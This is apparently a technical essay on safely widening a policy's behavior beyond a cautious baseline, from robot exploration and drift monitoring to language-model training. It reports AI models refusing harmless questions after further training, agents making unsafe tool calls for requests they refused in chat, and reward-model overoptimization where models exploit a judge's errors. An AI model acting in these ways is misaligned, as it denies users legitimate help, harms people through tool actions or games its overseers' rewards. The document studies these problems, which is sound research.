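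With a stricter definition of a violation, no action was always safe. The researchers set a budget of 10% and compared their method with randomly switching to the action estimated to be safest. Both methods brought the risk to about 10%.

| Losses that count as violations | Original risk | Decisions changed: by score / at random | Average loss: by score / at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 18% | 9% / 22% | 0.81 / 1.07 |
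| 3 or more | 19% | 11% / 22% | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| 2 or more | 24% | 16% / 19% | 0.61 / 0.67 |

The advantage was largest when the original policy needed the least correction. In another test, the method sent difficult multiple-choice questions from a small language model to a larger one and used 12% to 19% less computation than random switching at the same error rate. The larger model, which served as the fallback, was more accurate but still got 23.4% of the questions wrong.

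An operator with a capable candidate policy could use the cautious policy as the fallback. But calibration requires knowing what each policy's action would lead to in the same situation. For an X-ray with a known diagnosis, this is possible because the diagnosis determines the loss of every possible action. The robot's log records only what happened at the speed the robot used, so the operator would need a reliable simulator or new trials to find out where switching helps.

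## Widening the permitted range in stages and watching for change

The robot's clipped policy drives fast on about 4% of trips instead of 1%, so its next 1,000 trips should include about 40 fast ones, compared with 10 in the original log. If the logged collision rates are right, gathering this extra evidence will also raise the number of collisions from 14 to about 26. After each stage, the operator can recalibrate with the longer log and may be able to widen the permitted range further.

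Clipping can't permit an action that the cautious policy never took. To try one, the operator needs another reason to expect an acceptable outcome, usually that similar actions have similar outcomes.

### Expanding from a safe start

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. Each decision $x$ has an unknown score $f(x)$, and no trial may score below a threshold $h$. The user supplies at least one decision known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between decisions. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a smooth function along with the uncertainty of each prediction, gives every decision a confidence interval from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$. After each trial, the safe set becomes

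$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\{x' : \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two decisions. A new decision counts as safe if the score would stay above $h$ even when it falls as steeply as $L$ allows.

For the next trial, SafeOpt considers safe decisions that might have the highest score and those near the edge of the safe set, where a good result would certify new decisions as safe. It tries the one with the widest confidence interval.

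Suppose the operator tunes the robot's top speed using a score that rewards punctual deliveries and smooth driving. The score must stay at 6 or above, and it can change by at most 10 points for each 1 metre per second change in speed. The robot's current speed of 1 metre per second is safe. For simplicity, the robot always tries the fastest certified speed next.

| Speed tried (m/s) | Confidence interval for the score | Fastest speed certified (m/s) |
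|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8 to 10 | 1.20 |
| 1.20 | 9.5 to 11.5 | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | 11 to 13 | 2.05 |
| 2.05 | 8 to 10 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | 6 to 8 | 2.25 |

At the first speed, the lower end of the interval is 2 points above the threshold, which allows a step of 0.2. The last trial allows no further step because the lower end of its interval is at the threshold. More trials at 2.25 might narrow the interval to between 6.8 and 7.2, which would allow a step of 0.08.

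The best speed found is about 1.55 metres per second, but there could be a better one that SafeOpt never reaches. If 3.5 metres per second scored 14 but 2.5 scored only 5, the robot would have to pass through unsafe speeds to get there, and SafeOpt doesn't jump over them. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its result with the best decision that is safely reachable. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually comes within a chosen margin of that decision.

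The researchers tested SafeOpt on movie ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. It very rarely made an unsafe choice, while a standard optimizer without a safety limit soon did. But for the rat experiment, they fitted the model's smoothness settings to 351 recorded stimulations, including bad ones, and an operator who starts with a log of cautious behavior has no such data.

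### When the smoothness settings are wrong

If the operator had assumed a maximum slope of 5 instead of 10, the trial at 2.05 would have certified speeds up to 2.45. With a true score of 9 at 2.05 and a true slope of 10, the score at 2.45 would be 5, which is unsafe.

The confidence intervals need an assumption too. They extend $\beta_t$ standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and a valid choice is

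$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)\Big)}.$$

$R$ limits the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and $K_t$ describes how similar the tried decisions are to one another. $B$ is the difficult quantity. It is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how much and how sharply the function varies. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no practical way to derive such a limit for an unknown function. As far as they knew, every existing implementation had used a shortcut, often setting $\beta_t$ to 2, 3 or 4. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), an early application to flying robots, also dropped the Lipschitz constant and relied on the confidence intervals alone.

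To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The last column compares the result with the function's true maximum, measured from the safety threshold.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | The same, on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
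| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with the shortcut broke the safety limit, as did 1,338 of those with the low norm. The user had asked for a failure probability of 1%, or 100 runs. The average failure rates across functions were much lower, but an operator has only one unknown function and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. Raising the norm to be careful prevented violations, but more than two-thirds of the runs then never started.

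The kernel, the part of the model that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, can also cause violations. Fiedler and colleagues made similarity fade over a distance four times too long and report violations in 12.57% of all runs. They also report 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, which can't be lower than the average, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

LoSBO, the method in the last row, is their alternative. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe decision to try, and certifies new decisions from the measurement $y$ itself:

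$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

If the measurement error never exceeds $E$ and the slope never exceeds $L$, every trial is safe, even if the statistical model is poor. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a maximum slope more easily than a norm. In their experiments, however, they calculated the maximum slope from the true function and added 10%. An operator has to set the maximum slope from knowledge of the machine, because estimating it from trials requires trials that are already safe.

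### Later attempts to fix the settings

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice while they depend on a limit for the norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the norm from the trials. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far and uses a value near the top of their norms as the estimate. This estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. With the settings in these experiments, the theorem guarantees only about an 89% probability that every trial is safe. It also assumes that the true function resembles the random ones, which the researchers acknowledge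 is a form of prior knowledge.

Noise can invalidate the intervals too. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports a synthetic test in which standard safe algorithms ran unsafe trials when the measurements had occasional extreme errors. A version that accounted for such errors stayed safe and also tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm. Choosing the settings remains an open problem, and a review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), warns that safety depends heavily on them.

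### Comparing each trial with the cautious policy

A fixed threshold doesn't suit every decision. A doctor may want to know whether a patient did worse on a new treatment than on the usual one, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, adapt SafeOpt to this problem. They use weighted conformal prediction on the old policy's data to find an upper limit $\hat U_t$ on the outcome that the old policy would have produced. A trial with outcome $Y_t$ passes if

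$$Y_t-\hat U_t+\omega\ge 0,$$

where ω is the shortfall the user will tolerate.

Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points. The model predicts that standard care would have lowered it by 10, with an upper limit of 14. With a tolerance of 3, the drug must lower it by at least 11, so the trial passes by one point. With a tolerance of 1, the drug must lower it by at least 13, so the trial fails by one point, even though the drug probably did better than standard care.

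After each failure, the method widens its confidence intervals, which shrinks the safe set. It is designed to keep the share of failures at or below α, so it permits some violations, unlike the original SafeOpt. Because the upper limit is wrong with probability ε, the method uses a stricter target of $(\alpha-\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$. The experiments used an α of 10% and an ε of 1%, which gives a target of 9.1%.

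Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on movie ratings, using ten random seeds for each. Apparent violations stayed below a rate of 10%, and only a few were real. Ordinary optimization far exceeded the limit. With a larger tolerance, the method returned to standard care less often and found better decisions.

The guarantee depends on correct weights. When the researchers changed the situations partway through a synthetic test, violations stayed below the limit if they recalculated the weights, but the guarantee failed if they didn't. Avery and colleagues also stress that controlling the violation rate isn't enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine, because a patient who does slightly worse counts the same as one who dies.

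### Acting only where the fallback can recover

In SafeOpt, a trial has no effect on the next one. But with a moving machine, an action can be harmless now and still lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. A fallback controller lets a capable policy act in such settings, as long as each action leaves the fallback able to recover. Barrier-function filters apply a similar test with a learned score.

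The car in the forest needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Every 0.2 seconds, the candidate proposes an action, and the fallback is full braking. If the candidate proposes holding speed 45 metres from the tree, the car will be 41 metres away at the next decision and can still stop, so the action is allowed. If it proposes the same action at 41 metres, the car would end up 37 metres away, too close to stop, so the fallback brakes immediately. A check of only the current state would have allowed that action, and the car would have hit the tree at about 5.5 metres per second even with full braking from there.

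*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) combines this condition with SafeOpt's approach. The machine explores only states that it can safely reach and return from, and concentrates on the edge of that region, where new measurements might enlarge the region.

The log from cautious operation may not show whether the fallback can recover. A driver who never exceeded 10 metres per second has no record of braking from 20. The operator needs either a model of the brakes or separate braking tests that start just above 10 metres per second.

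### Slow laps that make faster ones possible

A record can also supply the proof of recoverability directly. If a car once finished a lap from a certain position at a certain speed, it should be able to do so again. Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, use this idea in a method called learning model predictive control:

1. Drive a slow, successful lap and store every state and action.
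2. Label each stored state with the time the car took to finish from there.
3. On the next lap, repeatedly plan a short stretch ahead. The car may drive in a new way during that stretch, but the plan must end among the stored states near that part of the track.
4. Choose the plan with the lowest total of its own duration and the remaining time from its final state.
5. Carry out the first action, plan again, and add the completed lap to the record.

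Suppose the slow lap took 40 seconds, and the car left a certain corner with 20 seconds to go. If the new plan reaches the same state half a second sooner, the car can repeat the old lap from there and finish in 39.5 seconds. The faster lap adds new states to the record, which the next lap can use to improve again. In experiments with a small race car, lap times fell until they levelled off, with the car driving at the limit of its handling.

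The plan may end at a stored state or at a weighted average of nearby stored states. If the car's motion is close to linear in that region, the average of two recoverable states is also recoverable. The track limits are convex in the coordinates that Rosolia and Borrelli use, so the average of two positions on the track is also on the track. An obstacle would break this argument, because if one lap passed it on the left and another on the right, the average could lie inside it.

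The method also predicts the car's motion from earlier laps. The tyres may behave differently at higher speeds, so the car may not reach the stored state at the end of its plan.

### Exploring from a conservative policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a conservative policy instead of a set of successful laps. Their method, SOOPER, gives each run a cost budget $d$ and lets the new policy take an action only if

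$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes this action and then follows the conservative policy. $Q$ includes a penalty for uncertainty about the machine's behavior. Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has already cost 4. If the predicted future cost is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the new policy may act. With a penalty of 4, the total is 11 and the conservative policy takes over. (The example ignores the discount γ.)

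As the machine gathers data, the penalty falls, so the same rule allows more actions. SOOPER speeds this up by rewarding the new policy for visiting uncertain situations while staying within the budget. During training in a learned simulator, a run ends whenever the conservative policy would take over, and the new policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from there. The new policy thus learns to avoid a takeover when it can safely earn more by itself.

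Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes a known limit on the norm of the machine's dynamics, and SafeOpt has problems with the same kind of quantity. In practice, they measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, but the networks can all fail to detect the same danger, as they did in the slippery-road test.

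The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. In five simulated tasks, the conservative policies came from simulators with the wrong dynamics, and SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limits throughout training on all five. The researchers also used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the conservative policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. That constraint limits total cost, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the car will never touch a tyre. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states for future work.

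### Monitoring after release

Even a well-tested policy can become unsafe if its surroundings change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, present a monitor that compares new outcomes with those used for calibration. For the robot, it could work as follows:

1. Predict how close the robot will come to an obstacle on each trip, and record the size $v$ of the prediction error.
2. Calculate a p-value, the weighted share of calibration errors that are larger than the new one, with ties split at random:

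$$p=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\big(\mathbf 1[v_i>v_{n+1}]+u\,\mathbf 1[v_i=v_{n+1}]\big).$$

3. Treat each trip as a bet on whether the p-value will be unusually low or high. Starting with one unit of money, multiply it after trip $t$ by $1+\varepsilon_t(p_t-0.5)$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is −1 to bet on low values, 1 to bet on high values and 0 to skip the bet.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches a threshold $c$.

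If nothing has changed, the p-values are evenly spread between zero and one, and no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $c$ times the starting stake is then at most $1/c$, so a threshold of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. With ordinary repeated tests, the chance of a false alarm would keep growing.

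If the errors become larger, the p-values fall. A strategy that always bets on low p-values gains 40% per trip when every p-value is 0.1, and reaches 100 after 14 trips. When every p-value is 0.4, it takes 49 trips to reach 100. The actual method spreads its money over several strategies because nobody knows beforehand which way the errors will move.

The weights prevent an alarm when only the mix of situations has changed and the calibration data can account for it. The operator knows the weights when the change comes from a wider speed policy, but has to estimate them when the routes or the weather change.

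### When to recalibrate and when to withdraw

WATCH runs a second monitor that tracks only the inputs, such as routes and weather, and starts the reweighting when they change. Together, the two monitors' results suggest the cause of a change. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis. If patients become younger and the data represent younger patients well, the model needs only new weights. If patients become much older, they may differ too much from those in the data for reweighting to work. A new microbe that is especially severe in children changes the outcomes even though the patients' ages stay the same. In simulations of these three cases, averaged over 20 random seeds, the main monitor raised an alarm in the second and third cases but not in the first.

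An operator could respond as follows:

| Inputs changed? | Main alarm? | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A mild change in the situations | Recalibrate with new weights |
| Yes | Yes | Situations the record hardly covers | Return to the cautious policy there and collect new data |
| No | Yes | The same situations now have different outcomes | Return to the cautious policy everywhere and recheck its risk too |

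The last case is the most serious because the old log no longer describes the results of either policy's actions, so even the fallback might be unsafe. For instance, if a software update has weakened the robot's brakes, slow trips need testing too.

The monitor detects change rather than excessive risk. It may never raise an alarm for a policy that exceeded the risk tolerance from the first day, and it can raise one because prediction errors have become smaller. The monitor relies on observed outcomes, so it works slowly when they take weeks to arrive. Limiting false alarms also doesn't limit how many collisions happen before a true alarm. The operator therefore still has to count violations and compare their rate with α.

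That count should be separate for each newly permitted range. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a week, 100 of them in a newly opened district. The collision rate is 1% in the familiar districts and 10% in the new one. The fleet will have about 109 collisions a week, compared with 100 if the new district were as safe as the others. Since the weekly total normally varies by about ten either way, the nine extra collisions would not stand out. In the new district alone, the operator would see about ten collisions instead of the expected one.

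## Applying these checks to language models

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the conversation so far, the action is a whole answer, and the model gives every possible answer a probability. The cautious policy π0 is an earlier version that has run for months with an accepted rate of harmful answers. The candidate π1 is a version the developer has trained further, perhaps to solve harder problems or use software tools.

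The developer can compute likelihood ratios exactly. A model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), so the probability of an answer is a product:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Standard language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the earlier model therefore always has full support for the later one. Overlap can still be poor, because small differences in token probability multiply over the length of an answer. If each token is 1% more likely under the later model than under the earlier one, an answer of 500 tokens is about 145 times as likely, and one of 5,000 tokens is about 4 × 10²¹ times as likely.

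Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, make this worse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) splits the KL divergence between two such models into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer. Even if the answers stay close, small differences per token add up over the reasoning. On one set of prompts, the divergence between a small instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model of the same size was 346 nats. That corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁵⁰, so no log of the first model's answers could be reweighted to represent the second.

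However, the developer can test the candidate more safely than the robot's operator can, because a fast trip can hurt someone as soon as it happens, while an answer can't hurt anyone until somebody reads it. The developer can draw 1,000 answers from the candidate in private and label them. If none is harmful, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence, without a likelihood ratio, that the true rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below about 0.3%.

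This works less well when the model uses tools, because sending an email or changing a record has effects outside the conversation. The developer must then block the calls or build a realistic copy of the environment. It also works only for harms that the labels describe. If raters marked only whether an answer helped with a crime, the developer can't tell from a log with no violations whether the model leaked private data. Kini and colleagues reviewed model reports and found that developers consistently tested for unsafe answers but seldom for other problems, such as stereotyping or privacy leaks. Developers also have to get the answers labeled, and for millions of answers they usually use another model.

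### Reward-model overoptimization

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score $R$, and the usual assumption is that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The scores contain errors, so training favors answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

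Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those comparisons. The researchers optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

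$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. For example, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, the gain from best-of-$n$ would be largest at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and zero at 16 nats. The researchers fitted the first formula to results with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

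In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

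More recent work asks how large a divergence a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, if true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the top answer among those, and the highest of $n$ normal draws lies on average no more than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $p$ at 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, an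 increase of only 38% for a thousand times as much data.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward the smallest model could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ (R² of 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (0.990), while growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly (0.571).

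The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats, whereas Kini and colleagues measured hundreds. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, without training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so developers shouldn't treat 2.3 nats as a limit for it. The result also concerns average reward, so it doesn't rule out rare catastrophic answers.

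### Why a judge loses accuracy as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimization as covariate shift. The reward model learns from the earlier model's answers but has to score the candidate's. Let $\theta_0$ be the reward model's best settings for the first kind of answer, $\theta^*$ its best settings for the second, and $\mathcal L_{\pi_1}$ its average error on the candidate's answers. By definition,

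$$\mathcal L_{\pi_1}(\theta_0)\ \ge\ \mathcal L_{\pi_1}(\theta^*).$$

Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and dislike any beyond that, but the earlier model never wrote more than 80. A reward model that can represent only a linear relationship between length and quality will learn that longer is better. This is correct for every summary in its data, but it will lead the candidate to write 200-word summaries. Training the reward model on another million comparisons of similarly short summaries would teach it the same relationship.

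The natural remedy is to retrain the reward model with more weight on the old answers that the candidate is likely to give. For a comparison between answers $a$ and $b$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\pi_0(b\mid x)}.$$

This product of two whole-answer ratios varies enormously. To keep it stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised it to the power 0.001 in their main language experiments, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty against the latest policy instead of the original one, since the retrained reward model should be accurate near the latest policy.

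On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. Much of this gain may come from moving the reference policy for the KL penalty rather than from the weights. In a separate single run, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference policy alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference policy has a drawback for an operator who starts with a cautious policy, because each round's penalty limits only the latest step. The policy can keep moving away from π0 without any new evidence that this is safe.

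A judge doesn't always lose accuracy quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Across 25,600 answers checked against an answer key, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout training, so the model was not over-rewarded on average. The run was short and used questions with known answers, but developers can check longer runs with little effort by labeling a sample of the current policy's answers at regular intervals and seeing whether the gap between reward and true accuracy is growing.

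### From refusing in conversation to acting with tools

Developers have long taught models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, where the model can only write text. An agent, as used here, is a model that can call software tools. A record of refusals in conversation contains no tool calls, so it has no overlap, in the sense used for the robot, with what an agent does. The developer has to hope that the model learned to avoid the harm and not just to write a refusal.

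*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model got each request once as ordinary chat and once with tools available, such as a tool for retrieving patient records. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. The table shows how often models made unsafe calls for requests they refused in chat. The last two columns separate cases with neutral instructions from those with explicit safety reminders.

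| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Neutral instructions | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often. The refusal rate in chat was therefore a poor guide to safety with tools. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended to avoid using tools for harmless requests.

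The requests were plain in both settings, but the versions with tools named particular tools, so the wording may have caused some of the difference. The researchers also didn't carry out the tool calls, and their rules cover only the 20 kinds of violation they thought of in advance. Even so, the gaps are too large to ignore for anyone planning to deploy one of these models as an agent based on its behavior in chat.

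Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models by measuring a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. This activity was weaker with tools than in chat for four of the five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but almost always because the model then called no tool. At least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. What the models learned from conversation seems to have more influence on whether they act than on which actions they choose.

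*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also compares the same system as a chatbot and as an agent, and finds that an agent can act unsafely even when its language is acceptable. It separates unsafe advice, unsafe tool calls that a safeguard blocks, and unsafe tool calls that change something. A developer's log should count these separately, because a policy that makes many blocked calls is riskier than its count of harms suggests.

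A test also has to include work that the agent should do. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this with 2,787 families of related tasks. No system it tested was consistently good at both completing authorized work and blocking hidden harm. Some developers already test the two settings separately. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models did, and kept helping with harmless security tasks.

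### Whether capability training erodes safe behavior

Training a model for a new skill can undo its earlier caution, even if the training data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model can lose most of its refusals after as few as 100 ordinary examples. Those results come from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is different. In this method, the model writes its own answers and earns a reward of one when a program confirms that the answer is correct, as in mathematics or coding. A KL penalty of strength τ holds it near the starting model. Suppose that an answer follows one of several paths $r$, with a chance $g(r)$ of being correct and a chance $s(r)$ of being safe. The best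 policy under the penalty multiplies each path's old probability by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\tau}$ and rescales, and the average safety then changes by at most

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)|}{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w]}.$$

If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose instead that half of the old model's answers take a shortcut. Those answers are safe 90% of the time, and the other half are safe 98% of the time. If training makes the shortcut twice as likely as the alternative, average safety falls from 94% to 92.7%, exactly the change the formula allows.

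A second bound, which requires no knowledge of the covariance, limits the change to the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the policies, or 33 percentage points in this example. In practice it is looser still, because the penalty for the researchers' largest model was only 0.001. With that penalty, a path with a one percentage point higher chance of success would become about 22,000 times as favored if training reached the optimum.

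The independence argument also has a gap. A mathematics reward doesn't score responses to requests for help with a crime, so in the theorem those responses don't change. But the theorem treats every prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can still remove refusals, even though those examples don't involve crime either. Whether verifiable rewards preserve safety therefore has to be measured.

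On average, the measured results look very good. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The average conceals a pattern that matters to anyone who starts from a cautious model, though. These are the rates on the largest set, with 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
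|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, coding | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
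| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements all come from a model that was not cautious initially. Every other model became somewhat more harmful on this set. Most of those changes are small enough to be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is about four standard errors. On the four smaller sets, its rate changed by at most 2.5 points. The evidence from Cho and colleagues therefore supports the claim that verifiable rewards erode caution much less than supervised fine-tuning does, but it doesn't justify skipping the check, since an operator with a tolerance of 12% would have had to reject the 32-billion-parameter model on the largest set.

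Kini and colleagues compared released reasoning models with instruction-tuned baselines and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The table gives the averages under neutral instructions. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

| Measure | Baseline | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
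| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Some behavior improved. For instance, when the prompt included examples of protecting personal data, distilled models leaked it 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the baseline. But reinforcement learning nearly tripled the rate of stereotyping, and all three kinds of training led models to refuse harmless questions.

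The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Kini and colleagues measured several other kinds of behavior, and a model can keep refusing harmful requests while its other answers get worse. The comparisons also differ. At least one of the reinforcement-learning models in Kini and colleagues' study, DeepScaleR, began as a distilled reasoning model rather than the instruction-tuned baseline, so some of the change attributed to reinforcement learning may have happened before it started. Both studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

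### Supervision from a less able model

As candidates improve, their answers may become too difficult for the earlier model, or for people, to judge. Weak-to-strong generalization is the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will do better than the supervisor. Researchers often report the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

$$\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

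If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels but would have reached 90% with correct labels, the share of the gap recovered is one half.

This is possible because the strong model may already know the task from its earlier training and need the labels only to find out what the developer wants. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, no simple rule fits the errors, so the strong model can learn the correct rule and ignore them. But if the supervisor is wrong about every case of a certain kind, the strong model can learn that mistake as part of the rule. A cautious supervisor is likely to make this second kind of mistake. It may mark every unfamiliar action as dangerous, or approve every harm too subtle for it to recognize.

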